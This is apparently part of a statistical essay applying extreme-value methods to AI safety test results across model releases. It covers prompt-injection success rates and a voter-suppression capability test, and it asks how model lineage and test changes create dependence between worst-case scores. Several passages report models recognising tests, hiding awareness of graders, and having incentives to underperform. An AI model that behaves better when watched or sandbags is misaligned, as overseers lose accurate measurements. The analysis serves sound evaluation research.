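Some short series of results exist. Developers publish a system card, a long document reporting safety test results, with most major models, and Anthropic's cards often repeat earlier models' results beside the new one's. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 did this. Anthropic then added results for Claude Sonnet 5, and in July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 added results for that model.

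Three tests cover several releases each. Two measure vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) uses 19 scenarios to estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The third measures a dangerous capability. A version of the model without most of its safety training runs a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting, and graders count how many of 70 criteria it meets.

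The table lists the models in order of release, and higher values are worse in every column. The Shade results are for models that reason before answering, without extra safeguards.

| Release | Figures published | Shade: attempts that succeeded | Shade: scenarios breached, of 40 | ART: success within 100 attempts | Campaign criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 12.71% | 36 | – | 41.8% |
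| Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 0.0% | 0 | 6.1% | 59.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | – | – | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 7.03% | 23 | 9.6% | 73.3% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.45% | 8 | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 0.31% | 7 | – | 50.8% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.56% | 13 | – | – |

No series has more than six values, and the first Shade value isn't comparable with the rest, because the attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6.

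None of the columns contains block maxima in the strict sense. The share of successful attempts is an average, as is the campaign score, which covers nine simulations. The count of breached scenarios is closer, because each scenario's result is the maximum over 200 attempts. But that result can only be yes or no, and the published figure adds up 40 of them. The ART column is similar, since it gives the probability that the best of 100 attempts succeeds.

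At least one attack in the Shade results succeeded against every model except Mythos Preview. Keeping only the worst case per release would therefore give the series 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which no GEV distribution fits. The campaign test could supply a graded maximum if Anthropic published the best of the nine simulations as well as their average. For prompt injection, the equivalent would be the success rate in the scenario where each model is most vulnerable.

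The averages can't replace the maxima, because they may rank models differently or fail to separate them. On ART, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, yet the rate of at least one success in 100 attempts was twice as high for Opus 4.8 as for Mythos 5. Rounding alone could hide such a gap. If attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.1% could correspond to a rate between about 5% and 14% over 100 attempts.

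Together, the two Shade columns give the counts needed to estimate the extremal index θ within a release. About 45 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly at random over the 40 scenarios, they would have breached about 27 of them, but they breached only 13. If all the successes in a scenario count as one cluster, θ is about 13/45, or 0.29. For Opus 4.8, which had about 560 successes in 23 scenarios, θ is about 0.04. Part of this clustering comes from the attacker, which may repeat whatever works.

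### Why a recorded maximum is a lower bound

More attempts can raise a recorded maximum but never lower it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The slower growth suggests that some scenarios are much harder to breach than others, and that extrapolating from single attempts would overstate the risk at 100 attempts.

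The test setting affects the worst-case score just as much. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a tester who used only that environment would have recorded a worst-case score of zero. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

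Human testers differ as well. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, specialists rated how much the model could help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. (Fable is the same model as Mythos, with more safeguards.) Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it 0. If only the third had taken part, the chemistry maximum would have been 0. In a separate exercise, Anthropic scientists found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

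Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Anthropic's red-teamers therefore worked mostly with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and gave it web search and research tools. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small share of harmful biology tasks.

A recorded maximum is a lower bound only if the grading is correct, because a single false positive can set the maximum. One Anthropic test checks whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies. Anthropic, which intends to drop the test, warns that the automatic scoring may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and may also reject valid ones.

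### The gap between detected and actual danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the idea of a lower bound into a probability model. They place all dangers on one scale, y, and suppose that a model's true level is y_t. Tests aimed above y_t always fail, so there are no false positives. Below y_t, tests detect a capability at a rate r(y), the test sensitivity, which may vary along the scale. The estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects, and its distribution is

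P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp{ −∫ r(u) du }, with the integral running from y to y_t.

The estimate is at or below y only if every test between y and y_t misses, and the exponential is the probability that they all miss. If r is a constant k, the gap between the true and detected levels is exponentially distributed with mean 1/k, apart from a small correction near the bottom of the scale.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. Their results imply that the two cases they compare have sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit. With a sensitivity of 2, the average gap is 0.5, and testers are almost certain to notice that models have crossed the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the average gap is 2, and testers have an 8% chance of still having missed the crossing when models reach 10. If models advance by one unit per time step, the expected delay before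 detection is 0.5 steps in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

They then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 9% in the well-tested case and 41% in the other case. The lack of hard tests also flattens the record. When models are at level 10, the tests have a 67% chance, exp(−0.1 × 4), of detecting nothing above level 6, however sensitive they are below it.

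The recorded maxima across a series of releases therefore depend on the tests as well as the models. If testers raised the sensitivity from 0.5 to 2 between two equally dangerous releases, the average recorded score would rise by 1.5 units. If the models' capabilities rose past the well-tested range, successive scores would cluster near the top of that range. Like ties at a ceiling, this clustering could be mistaken for strong dependence, even though the true levels were still rising.

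The model of Bova and colleagues also introduces some dependence between releases. They assume for most purposes that a test result persists as capabilities advance, so the estimate of danger at each release is at least as high as the previous maximum. That is reasonable for the frontier of AI capability as a whole, but it does not describe the scores of individual releases, which fell as often as they rose in the table above.

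Finding r(y) is the hard part in practice. Bova and colleagues concede that the estimator's distribution will usually be hard to quantify accurately. Using a single scale of danger is also a strong simplification, because a model that is skilled at virology may not be skilled at hacking.

### One model, two sets of scores

Scores can change from one report to the next because the tests changed, as well as because the models did. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July and reported it again in September, and most of its scores were different even though the model was the same.

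| Test of Opus 5, with reasoning | July 2026 | September 2026 | Main changes to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding scenarios breached in 200 attempts | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 | Some requests went to an older model |
| The same scenarios, stronger attacker | – | 40 of 40 | Longer training on more varied attacks |
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | Nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks; older model answered some requests |
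| Browser environments breached in 10 attempts | 11 of 129 | 7 of 110 | Different set of environments; older model answered some requests |

The attacker and its training explain the second row, and fallbacks to an older model explain the first. Anthropic's products use classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8 to answer. The external tests included these fallbacks for the first time in September. Opus 4.8 is much easier to fool, and it answered 57% of the valid requests meant for Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks in this test, scored 7 of 40 in both cards.

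Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tied at 31 of 40 in the September test, but most of the test measured a third model, Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of the requests meant for Fable 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The tie is therefore weak evidence about whether a model inherits its predecessor's weaknesses. It still describes what a user of either product would face, since users get the fallbacks too.

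Comparing scores across cards can also hide real progress. On September's version of the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time against Opus 5 and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, a nearly fivefold drop. Measured against Opus 5's 2.0% on July's version, the drop would appear to be only a halving.

This benchmark had replaced ART, on which Claude models had scored near the best possible result for several releases. The replacement reduced the largest reported block from 100 attempts to 15. In the running example, cutting a block of independent attempts to 15% of its size lowers the 0.95 quantile from 2.57 to about 1.0. *Gray Swan*, a summary of the firm's work for Anthropic, notes that the two companies found and corrected grading errors in ART, so earlier ART results may not match later ones.

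The campaign test stayed useful for an even shorter time. In July Anthropic replaced the average over 70 criteria with the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty, scored out of 32. On the voter-suppression task, Sonnet 5 scored 18.5, Mythos 5 24.0 and Opus 5 23.5. By September Mythos 5.1 had reached 29.5, and Anthropic judged the new version saturated. The score fell in the range the company associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk, but it called the result inconclusive because of this saturation and because the targets were simulated people.

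Small technical changes to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic updated the software for a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59, respectively, on the new one. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but many differences between successive releases are no larger.

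Graders also change between releases. For its test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic switched the automated grader from one Claude model to a newer one and warned that scores might shift. When a version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a safety test, OpenAI traced part of the drop to the grader and part to a real regression. OpenAI also drew its prompt-injection tests for that model from the same data it used for training, so they measured resistance only to known attacks.

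Gray Swan's benchmarks also have a selection effect. The attacks come from competitions against particular models, and those models tend to do worse on the benchmarks because competitors tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic now leaves such models out of the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes older releases from the table each time a new competition supplies attacks.

Pooling results across developers would lengthen the record, but it would also mix different tests. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish on prompt injection and found differences that prevent a quick comparison.

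A maximum is noisy even when the test doesn't change. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5, Shade's success rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. In the newly breached scenarios, one attempt out of 200 had succeeded where none had before. Anthropic found that the difference could easily be due to chance. A gap of about three scenarios between two releases is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

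### Models that recognise tests

A model that picks up signs of a test may behave better than it would in use, which lowers its recorded worst-case score. It may also hide an ability. Bova and colleagues list incentives to underperform among the reasons test sensitivity may fall at higher levels of danger, where a block-maxima analysis most depends on it.

The tendency to voice suspicion of being tested has both risen and fallen between releases. In Anthropic's most realistic test of misbehaviour, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 6% of runs, significantly more than earlier models. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, and Anthropic called the overall level of awareness "concerningly high". Opus 5, released a few weeks later, voiced such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not identify why. Not mentioning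 a test is poor evidence that a model is unaware of it, though, because Anthropic also found signs in Opus 5's internal activity that it sometimes knew about a grader without saying so.

It is uncertain how much evaluation awareness distorts the scores. Anthropic intervened on Mythos 5 to make it less aware of tests and saw no dramatic change in its behaviour, which suggests that awareness was not masking serious misbehaviour in those settings. OpenAI was more guarded in a clarification it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence against the findings on evaluation awareness.

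Scores can be adjusted for unequal numbers of attempts, but no similar correction exists for evaluation awareness. If awareness lowered every score by the same amount, it would only shift the location parameter μ, but if it varies from release to release, it adds variation to the series, and a trend in awareness would look like a trend in safety.

### When an earlier model's evidence replaces a new test

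Some releases get fewer tests because the developer expects them to resemble earlier ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks, separates each model's system card from a periodic risk report on all of the company's models. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, explains that when a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous risk report. For models that do not advance the frontier, the company may skip some of the most laborious studies because it considers the results unlikely to change the assessment. These studies include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

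Anthropic applied this reasoning in its June and July cards. It reported fewer evaluations for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 because Sonnet 5 did not advance the public frontier and so posed "a more bounded and predictable set of risks". Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, citing other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field.

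Anthropic also uses comparisons with earlier models to justify caution. It treats Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons partly because Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that were already treated this way. An error here would lead to some unnecessary safeguards, whereas an error about the higher threshold could leave a dangerous model without enough of them.

Evidence about one release can replace a test of another only if their scores are strongly dependent. In the running example with α = 0.7, if one release has the median score of 0.36, the next release's conditional 0.95 quantile is still 2.03. For that quantile to lie within half a unit of the last score, α would have to be about 0.18, which corresponds to a tail dependence χ of about 0.87. Developers who rely on an earlier model's results are in effect assuming dependence of roughly this strength,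 unless they have separate grounds to believe that the new model is weaker.

A model's general capability does not reliably predict its worst-case score. In the September test, 2.68% of attempts by Shade's older attacker succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker reversed the order, succeeding in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Evidence that one model is safer than another may not hold under a stronger attack, and light testing of a release will not reveal the reversal.

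Developers are also more likely to test a model lightly when they expect it to score low, so the gaps are not random and the adjustment for missing observations does not apply. Anthropic leaves out tests only when it expects them to find nothing, so the series will contain few unexpectedly high scores from lightly tested models, whether or not they are safe.

Assessments that rely on the same evidence also share its errors. In July Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 the higher rating of low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations that its internal tests had not caught. If the Fable 5 assessment had missed the same kind of behaviour, the Opus 5 assessment would have repeated the omission.

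## Shared lineage as a source of dependence

A developer who uses an older model's score in place of a new test is relying on lineage, meaning whatever one release inherits from another. Weights, the numbers set during training, are the most direct inheritance. *PhyloLM* (2024) gives the example of Mistral 7B, a small open model from which OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha both descend. Releases with separate weights can still share training data, or one may be trained on another's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

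Safety training and safeguards also carry over between releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful change in the next system card's summary of training, though such summaries contain little information about which data or weights the models share. Some of a release's answers may even come from an older model, though Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

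Testers also tend to use the same prompts for every release, which can produce correlations between scores that look just like those caused by shared lineage.

### One model released twice

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. An analyst has to decide whether to count the two releases as one block or two.

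For a dangerous capability, Mythos and Fable should contribute one maximum between them. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so its score is closer to what the model can do, and a second score from Fable would either repeat that result or measure the safeguards. Counting both would distort the analysis. Suppose a developer releases 12 independent models, each in two versions with identical scores. The series then has 24 maxima and 23 neighbouring pairs, of which 12 are exact ties. The correlation between neighbours is near 0.5 even though no model inherited anything from another, and standard errors that assume independence are too small by a factor of 1.4.

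If the question is what users can do with each product, there are two blocks, at least in biology and cybersecurity. Safeguards don't fail at random. If they stopped a random 99% of dangerous attempts, Fable's maximum would be the largest of one hundredth as many scores, and in the running example the adjustment for unequal blocks would lower its 0.95 quantile from 2.57 to −1.78. But an attacker who finds a reliable way past the safeguards gets every attempt through, and the two maxima are then nearly equal. The logistic model does not fit maxima that are usually far apart and occasionally almost identical, whatever the value of α.

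It seems best to keep one series for capability, using the version with the fewest safeguards, and to study failures of the safeguards separately. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models partly follows this approach, using Mythos where the underlying capability matters and Fable where the user's experience does.

### Errors within and across families

Published studies of related models measure ordinary errors, not worst-case scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random.

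On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and another 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, where the architecture was often unknown, the company effect was only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models with no recorded connection, which was about 40% on Hugging Face for models of average accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more, regardless of which company made them.

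Some pairs were much closer. A Llama model with vision and the text-only Llama model it was apparently built on gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For a Google model and a model from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Public records of lineage may therefore be incomplete.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on 20,001 questions about images. The average correlation in accuracy on individual questions was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. By a measure based on the whole correlation matrix, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. Family membership explains little of the reduction from 17, since the same measure would still give about 3.1 if every pair had the cross-family correlation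 of 0.53.

A third study found almost no family effect. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 estimation problems, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. The models' average errors on each problem had a correlation of 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for pairs from different families, a difference chance could easily explain. The correlation was somewhat higher for models of the same generation, at 0.871 compared with 0.824 for other pairs.

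The two studies may disagree because they use "family" differently. Bugaud's largest family includes three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, and another is a single model with two prompts. The families in the estimation study are made up of separately named models, mostly of different sizes. Shared weights may matter much more than a shared maker, but neither study tested the two separately.

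### How test items can imitate lineage

Two unrelated models will both fail a hard question and both pass an easy one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

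When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them disappeared, but this does not prove the models independent. The fit had attributed their shared failures to question difficulty, and the correlation returned when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that some set of hidden question properties can account for any pattern of right and wrong answers, with the models independent once those properties are known. An analyst therefore cannot determine from the results how much of the correlation comes from lineage without first assuming something about the questions.

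Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes, but the correlation is weak evidence about lineage because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who drew their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, without reading the questions, would have errors correlated at 0.75 if half the answers were yes.

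Some dependence remains in more careful comparisons. In an exploratory check, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) ranked 276 pairs of models by the correlation that remained after allowing for question difficulty. A pair of Phi models ranked first and a pair of Llama models second. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how alike 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together, then examined their failures on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement the questions alone would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. The link was modest but had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. However, their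 method measures similarity of output, which need not come from shared lineage.

In a series of maxima, a test that never changes causes less trouble, because its hard prompts raise the location μ equally for every release and the fitted μ includes the effect. Changing the test can make neighbouring maxima correlated even when the releases are independent. For example, if 20 independent releases have the running example's distribution and a new test after the tenth raises every later location by two units, the correlation is about 0.4, almost as high as in the Antarctic series.

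### Why more prompts do not separate two releases

Longer blocks weaken the dependence between weather maxima by putting more time between them. Adding prompts to the tests of AI models doesn't do the same for their worst-case scores, because the releases remain just as closely related. If a base model makes its descendants more willing to help with dangerous requests in general, this affects the next release's responses to every prompt, including any that testers add.

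The effect of shared lineage on the maximum can be modeled by treating each score as B + e, where B is a shift that two related releases share and e is specific to one prompt in one release. Each release's maximum is then B plus its largest e. More prompts raise the largest e but do not change B. Suppose the e values are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and B is normal across lineages with standard deviation 0.3.

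| Prompts per release | Correlation between the two maxima |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 |

When e is normal, adding prompts to the test raises the correlation between the maxima, because the largest e then varies less while B varies as much as before. If e has an exponential tail, the correlation hardly changes once there are many prompts. If the tail is heavy, the correlation falls, because the spread of the largest e keeps growing and eventually far exceeds that of B.

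Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors across repeated attempts came from its average error on each problem, which all its answers to that problem share. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

A release can also inherit weaknesses on individual prompts, so that it tends to fail on the same prompts as its predecessor, with no shift in its scores on the others. As an earlier example showed, this dependence may fade as the test grows, unless the same few prompts always produce the worst score.

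### Chain, common factor and tree

In a chain, each release descends from the one before, and the first-order Markov model fits exactly if the last score contains everything relevant to the next. In a common-factor structure, a developer makes several releases separately from one base model, so they share its shift B but do not inherit from one another.

The logistic formula describes this second case too. Let each release's maximum be B plus its own part, and let the own parts be independent Gumbel variables with location 0 and scale s. Given B, the chance that maxima 1 to k stay below z₁ to z_k is

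exp{ −A · (e^(−z₁/s) + … + e^(−z_k/s)) }, where A = e^(B/s).

Suppose that A has a positive stable distribution with index α, a heavy-tailed distribution for which the average of e^(−tA) is exp(−t^α). Averaging over A and converting each maximum to the unit Fréchet scale gives

P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, X_k ≤ x_k) = exp{ −(x₁^(−1/α) + … + x_k^(−1/α))^α }

For k = 2 this is the bivariate logistic distribution. The parameter α is the scale of a release's own part divided by the scale of its whole maximum. With α = 0.7, the shared shift accounts for 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the variance.

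It therefore takes a third release to show whether one of two releases descends from the other or both come from a common base. The table gives the chance that the third release's worst-case score exceeds 2.57, the marginal 0.95 quantile, when α = 0.7.

| Previous two scores, in order | Chain | Common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36, then 0.36 | 2% | 2% |
| 2.57, then 0.36 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.36, then 2.57 | 21% | 3% |
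| 2.57, then 2.57 | 21% | 39% |

In a chain, only the latest score helps predict the next one. When releases share a base model as a common factor, an ordinary score from any sibling is good evidence that the base is ordinary and that a high score came from something specific to that release. Two high scores suggest that the base is the cause. A developer who fits a chain to such releases will overestimate the risk of another high score after one bad result and underestimate it after two.

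The structures also differ over longer runs. For 20 releases from one base, the chance that at least one exceeds 2.57 is 34%, compared with about 45% in the chain and 64% under independence. If the developer switches to a new, independent base after every m releases, the extremal index of the series is m^(α−1). For m = 5 this is 0.62, close to the chain's 0.58, so average cluster size hardly distinguishes the two. Forecasts just after a switch do distinguish them, because the chain model still conditions on the last score, while the correct quantile is the marginal one.

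A branching tree, such as a family of related languages, combines both kinds of descent. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that a single effect for each language family captures only part of the shared ancestry, because it ignores the branches inside the family. Linguists increasingly use explicit family trees instead.

| Structure | Earlier scores that help the forecast | Does the first-order model fit? |
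|---|---|---|
| Chain | The last release's | Yes |
| Common factor | Those of all releases from the same base | Only for a single pair |
| Branching tree | The parent's, if it is known | Yes, if the parent replaces the previous release |

An outsider may be able to reconstruct an undisclosed family tree from the models' outputs. *PhyloLM* applied methods from genetics to five Mistral-family models whose creators had disclosed how they were related, and recovered the correct tree. However, the method places every model at the tip of a branch, even an ancestor such as Mistral 7B. A tree also can't represent a model distilled from several others, because that model has several parents.

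### When developers patch the last failure

Releases are linked by developers' reactions to bad scores as well as by inheritance. The simplest reaction is to fix the worst failure and leave the rest alone. This lowers the next maximum but usually doesn't make successive maxima negatively dependent. If nothing else changes, the next maximum is the previous release's second-highest score, which tends to be high when the maximum was very high. For many independent scores with an exponential tail, the two have a correlation of 0.63.

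Dependence becomes negative when the developer's reaction to a high score outweighs what the next release inherits. Suppose that maxima are otherwise independent, but a score above 2.57 leads the developer to add safety training that lowers the next release's location by 1. The chance of a second score above 2.57 then falls from 5% to 1.2%. If the developer doesn't add this training after ordinary scores, dependence can be positive through most of the range and negative at the top. A logistic fit would miss this reversal and set the conditional quantile too high after an alarming result, making the developer somewhat more cautious than necessary.

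A narrow patch is more dangerous than a broad one. If developers train against the prompts in the test, the recorded maximum drops, but a reworded request may still elicit the same behavior. The series then shows negative dependence that is absent from the behavior users and attackers would encounter.

Patching may also affect only some scores. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The cause is unclear from these results, but they are a reason to estimate dependence separately for each test.

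### Measuring dependence in the tail

The correlation between ordinary errors can understate the dependence between maxima, as when scores share a common shift, or overstate it, as when scores are normal and related only prompt by prompt. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates are an even less direct measure of tail dependence χ, because they are based on which wrong answer a model gave, not how harmful it was.

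Testers can measure dependence among the highest scores with only two related releases. They give both the same 10,000 prompts, with equal numbers of attempts, and compare the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each. If the scores were independent, the two lists would share about one prompt. Testers then repeat the comparison for the top ten. If the proportion of shared prompts stays roughly constant, the releases probably share their worst weaknesses. With correlated normal scores, the proportion would fall. A control pair of unrelated models would show how much of the overlap comes from the prompts.

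This comparison ranks each release's prompts only against one another, so it cannot detect a shift that raises every score. Detecting such a shift takes many parent–child pairs. Testers could split the prompts at random, take the parent's maximum from one half and the child's from the other, and count how often the child's maximum is extreme when the parent's is. Using different prompts for parent and child prevents one unusual prompt from producing both maxima.

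At the 0.95 quantile, the logistic model gives a repeat rate of 40% and the Gaussian model gives 22%. Testers would need about 46 extreme parents to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, and since only one parent in 20 is extreme, that requires more than 900 parent-child pairs. No single developer has released that many models. The Hugging Face leaderboard lists over 2,000 models, many of them derived from a few open bases, so it may allow a first estimate. However, pairs that share a parent would provide less information than independent pairs, and it is unknown whether small open models resemble frontier models in this respect.

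## Estimating dependence and trend from a few releases

The logistic Markov model has four parameters (μ, σ, ξ and α), and a linear trend in the location adds a fifth. A developer has to estimate them from one score per release, perhaps five to fifteen scores in all.

### What ten releases contain

Ten independent releases have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of containing no score above the 0.95 quantile. Dependence makes such an empty record more likely. Lombardo, Napolitano and colleagues, in *On the exact distribution of correlated extremes in hydrology*, use a simple Markov model in which the chance that a value stays below a level depends only on whether the previous value did. The chance that n values in a row all stay below x is then

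F(x) · [H(x)/F(x)]^(n−1)

where F(x) is the chance for one value and H(x) the chance for two neighbours together. At the 0.95 quantile of the running example with α = 0.7, F is 0.95 and H is 0.92, which gives 71% for ten releases.

Two extreme releases in a row are much rarer. With α = 0.7, there is a 2% chance that both scores in a neighbouring pair exceed the 0.95 quantile, so a developer would need about 50 releases to expect one such pair.

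The GEV parameters are almost as hard to estimate. Even if the ten maxima are independent and ξ is known to be 0, the standard error of the estimated 0.95 quantile is about 0.9σ. Estimating ξ as well makes it larger.

Hydrologists and engineers would not normally work with so few values. Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues (2026), who estimate extreme waves for offshore wind farms in *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate*, ask for at least 20 to 30 years of monthly maxima, or 240 to 360 values, to estimate a 100-year level. Lombardo and colleagues argue that even a few tens of years of correlated extremes are too few to estimate a limiting distribution precisely.

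### The polar temperatures as a benchmark

Russell and Huang's two series of annual minimum temperatures are several times longer than any series of releases, so they give an idea of how precise a developer's estimates could be at best. The table shows posterior means, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Antarctic station, 1947–1993 | Soviet Arctic station, 1936–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic parameter α | 0.66 (0.37 to 0.89) | 0.81 (0.61 to 0.97) |
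| Warming, °C a year, assuming independence | 0.135 (0.043 to 0.226) | 0.019 (−0.014 to 0.052) |
| Warming, °C a year, with dependence | 0.120 (−0.051 to 0.280) | 0.022 (−0.021 to 0.065) |
| 0.95 level for the next minimum, assuming independence | −21.97 °C | −46.13 °C |
| 0.95 level for the next minimum, with dependence | −18.88 °C | −45.65 °C |

The Antarctic interval for α corresponds to a tail dependence χ between 0.15 and 0.71. Extreme years come in clusters averaging about 1.2 years at the low end of that range and about five at the high end, so nearly half a century of data was not enough to tell whether the dependence was slight or strong.

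Allowing for dependence made the interval for the Antarctic warming rate 1.8 times as wide, about the width expected from 14 independent minima spread over the same 47 years. The mean estimate of σ rose from 4.35 to 5.42 degrees, probably because a dependent series covers less of its distribution in a given time, so the same observed spread implies a larger true spread.

For the Soviet station, Russell and Huang report a shift of nearly one degree in the 0.95 level in their text, but their tables give only about half a degree. The interval for warming at that station includes zero whether or not the model includes dependence. Even so, the model with both trend and dependence scored best at both stations on the deviance information criterion, which balances fit against complexity.

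*A novel method to test for significant trends in extreme values* (2013) found, as Zhu and colleagues did, that extreme cold temperatures at the Antarctic station were rising, even after allowing for serial dependence. It applied quantile regression to every temperature in the record instead of only one per year. An analyst of AI models can similarly estimate each release's location from all of its scores instead of only the maximum.

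### Two explanations for the same rise

Trend and dependence are hard to tell apart because both make neighbouring maxima similar. Suppose the maxima of ten releases are independent and follow the running example's distribution, except that the location rises by 0.4 with each release. The correlation between neighbours is then about 0.4 on average, close to the Antarctic figure of 0.46. An analyst who leaves out the trend will attribute this correlation to dependence.

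Dependence can also look like a trend. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.46, and the correlation decays geometrically with the gap between releases, a series with no trend will often drift up or down for several releases. The usual standard error for a fitted slope is then too small by a factor of about 1.6, and a test with a nominal 5% error rate will detect a trend in about one in five series that have none. Lombardo and colleagues suspect that dependence has been mistaken for a trend in much of the recent literature on changing hydrological extremes.

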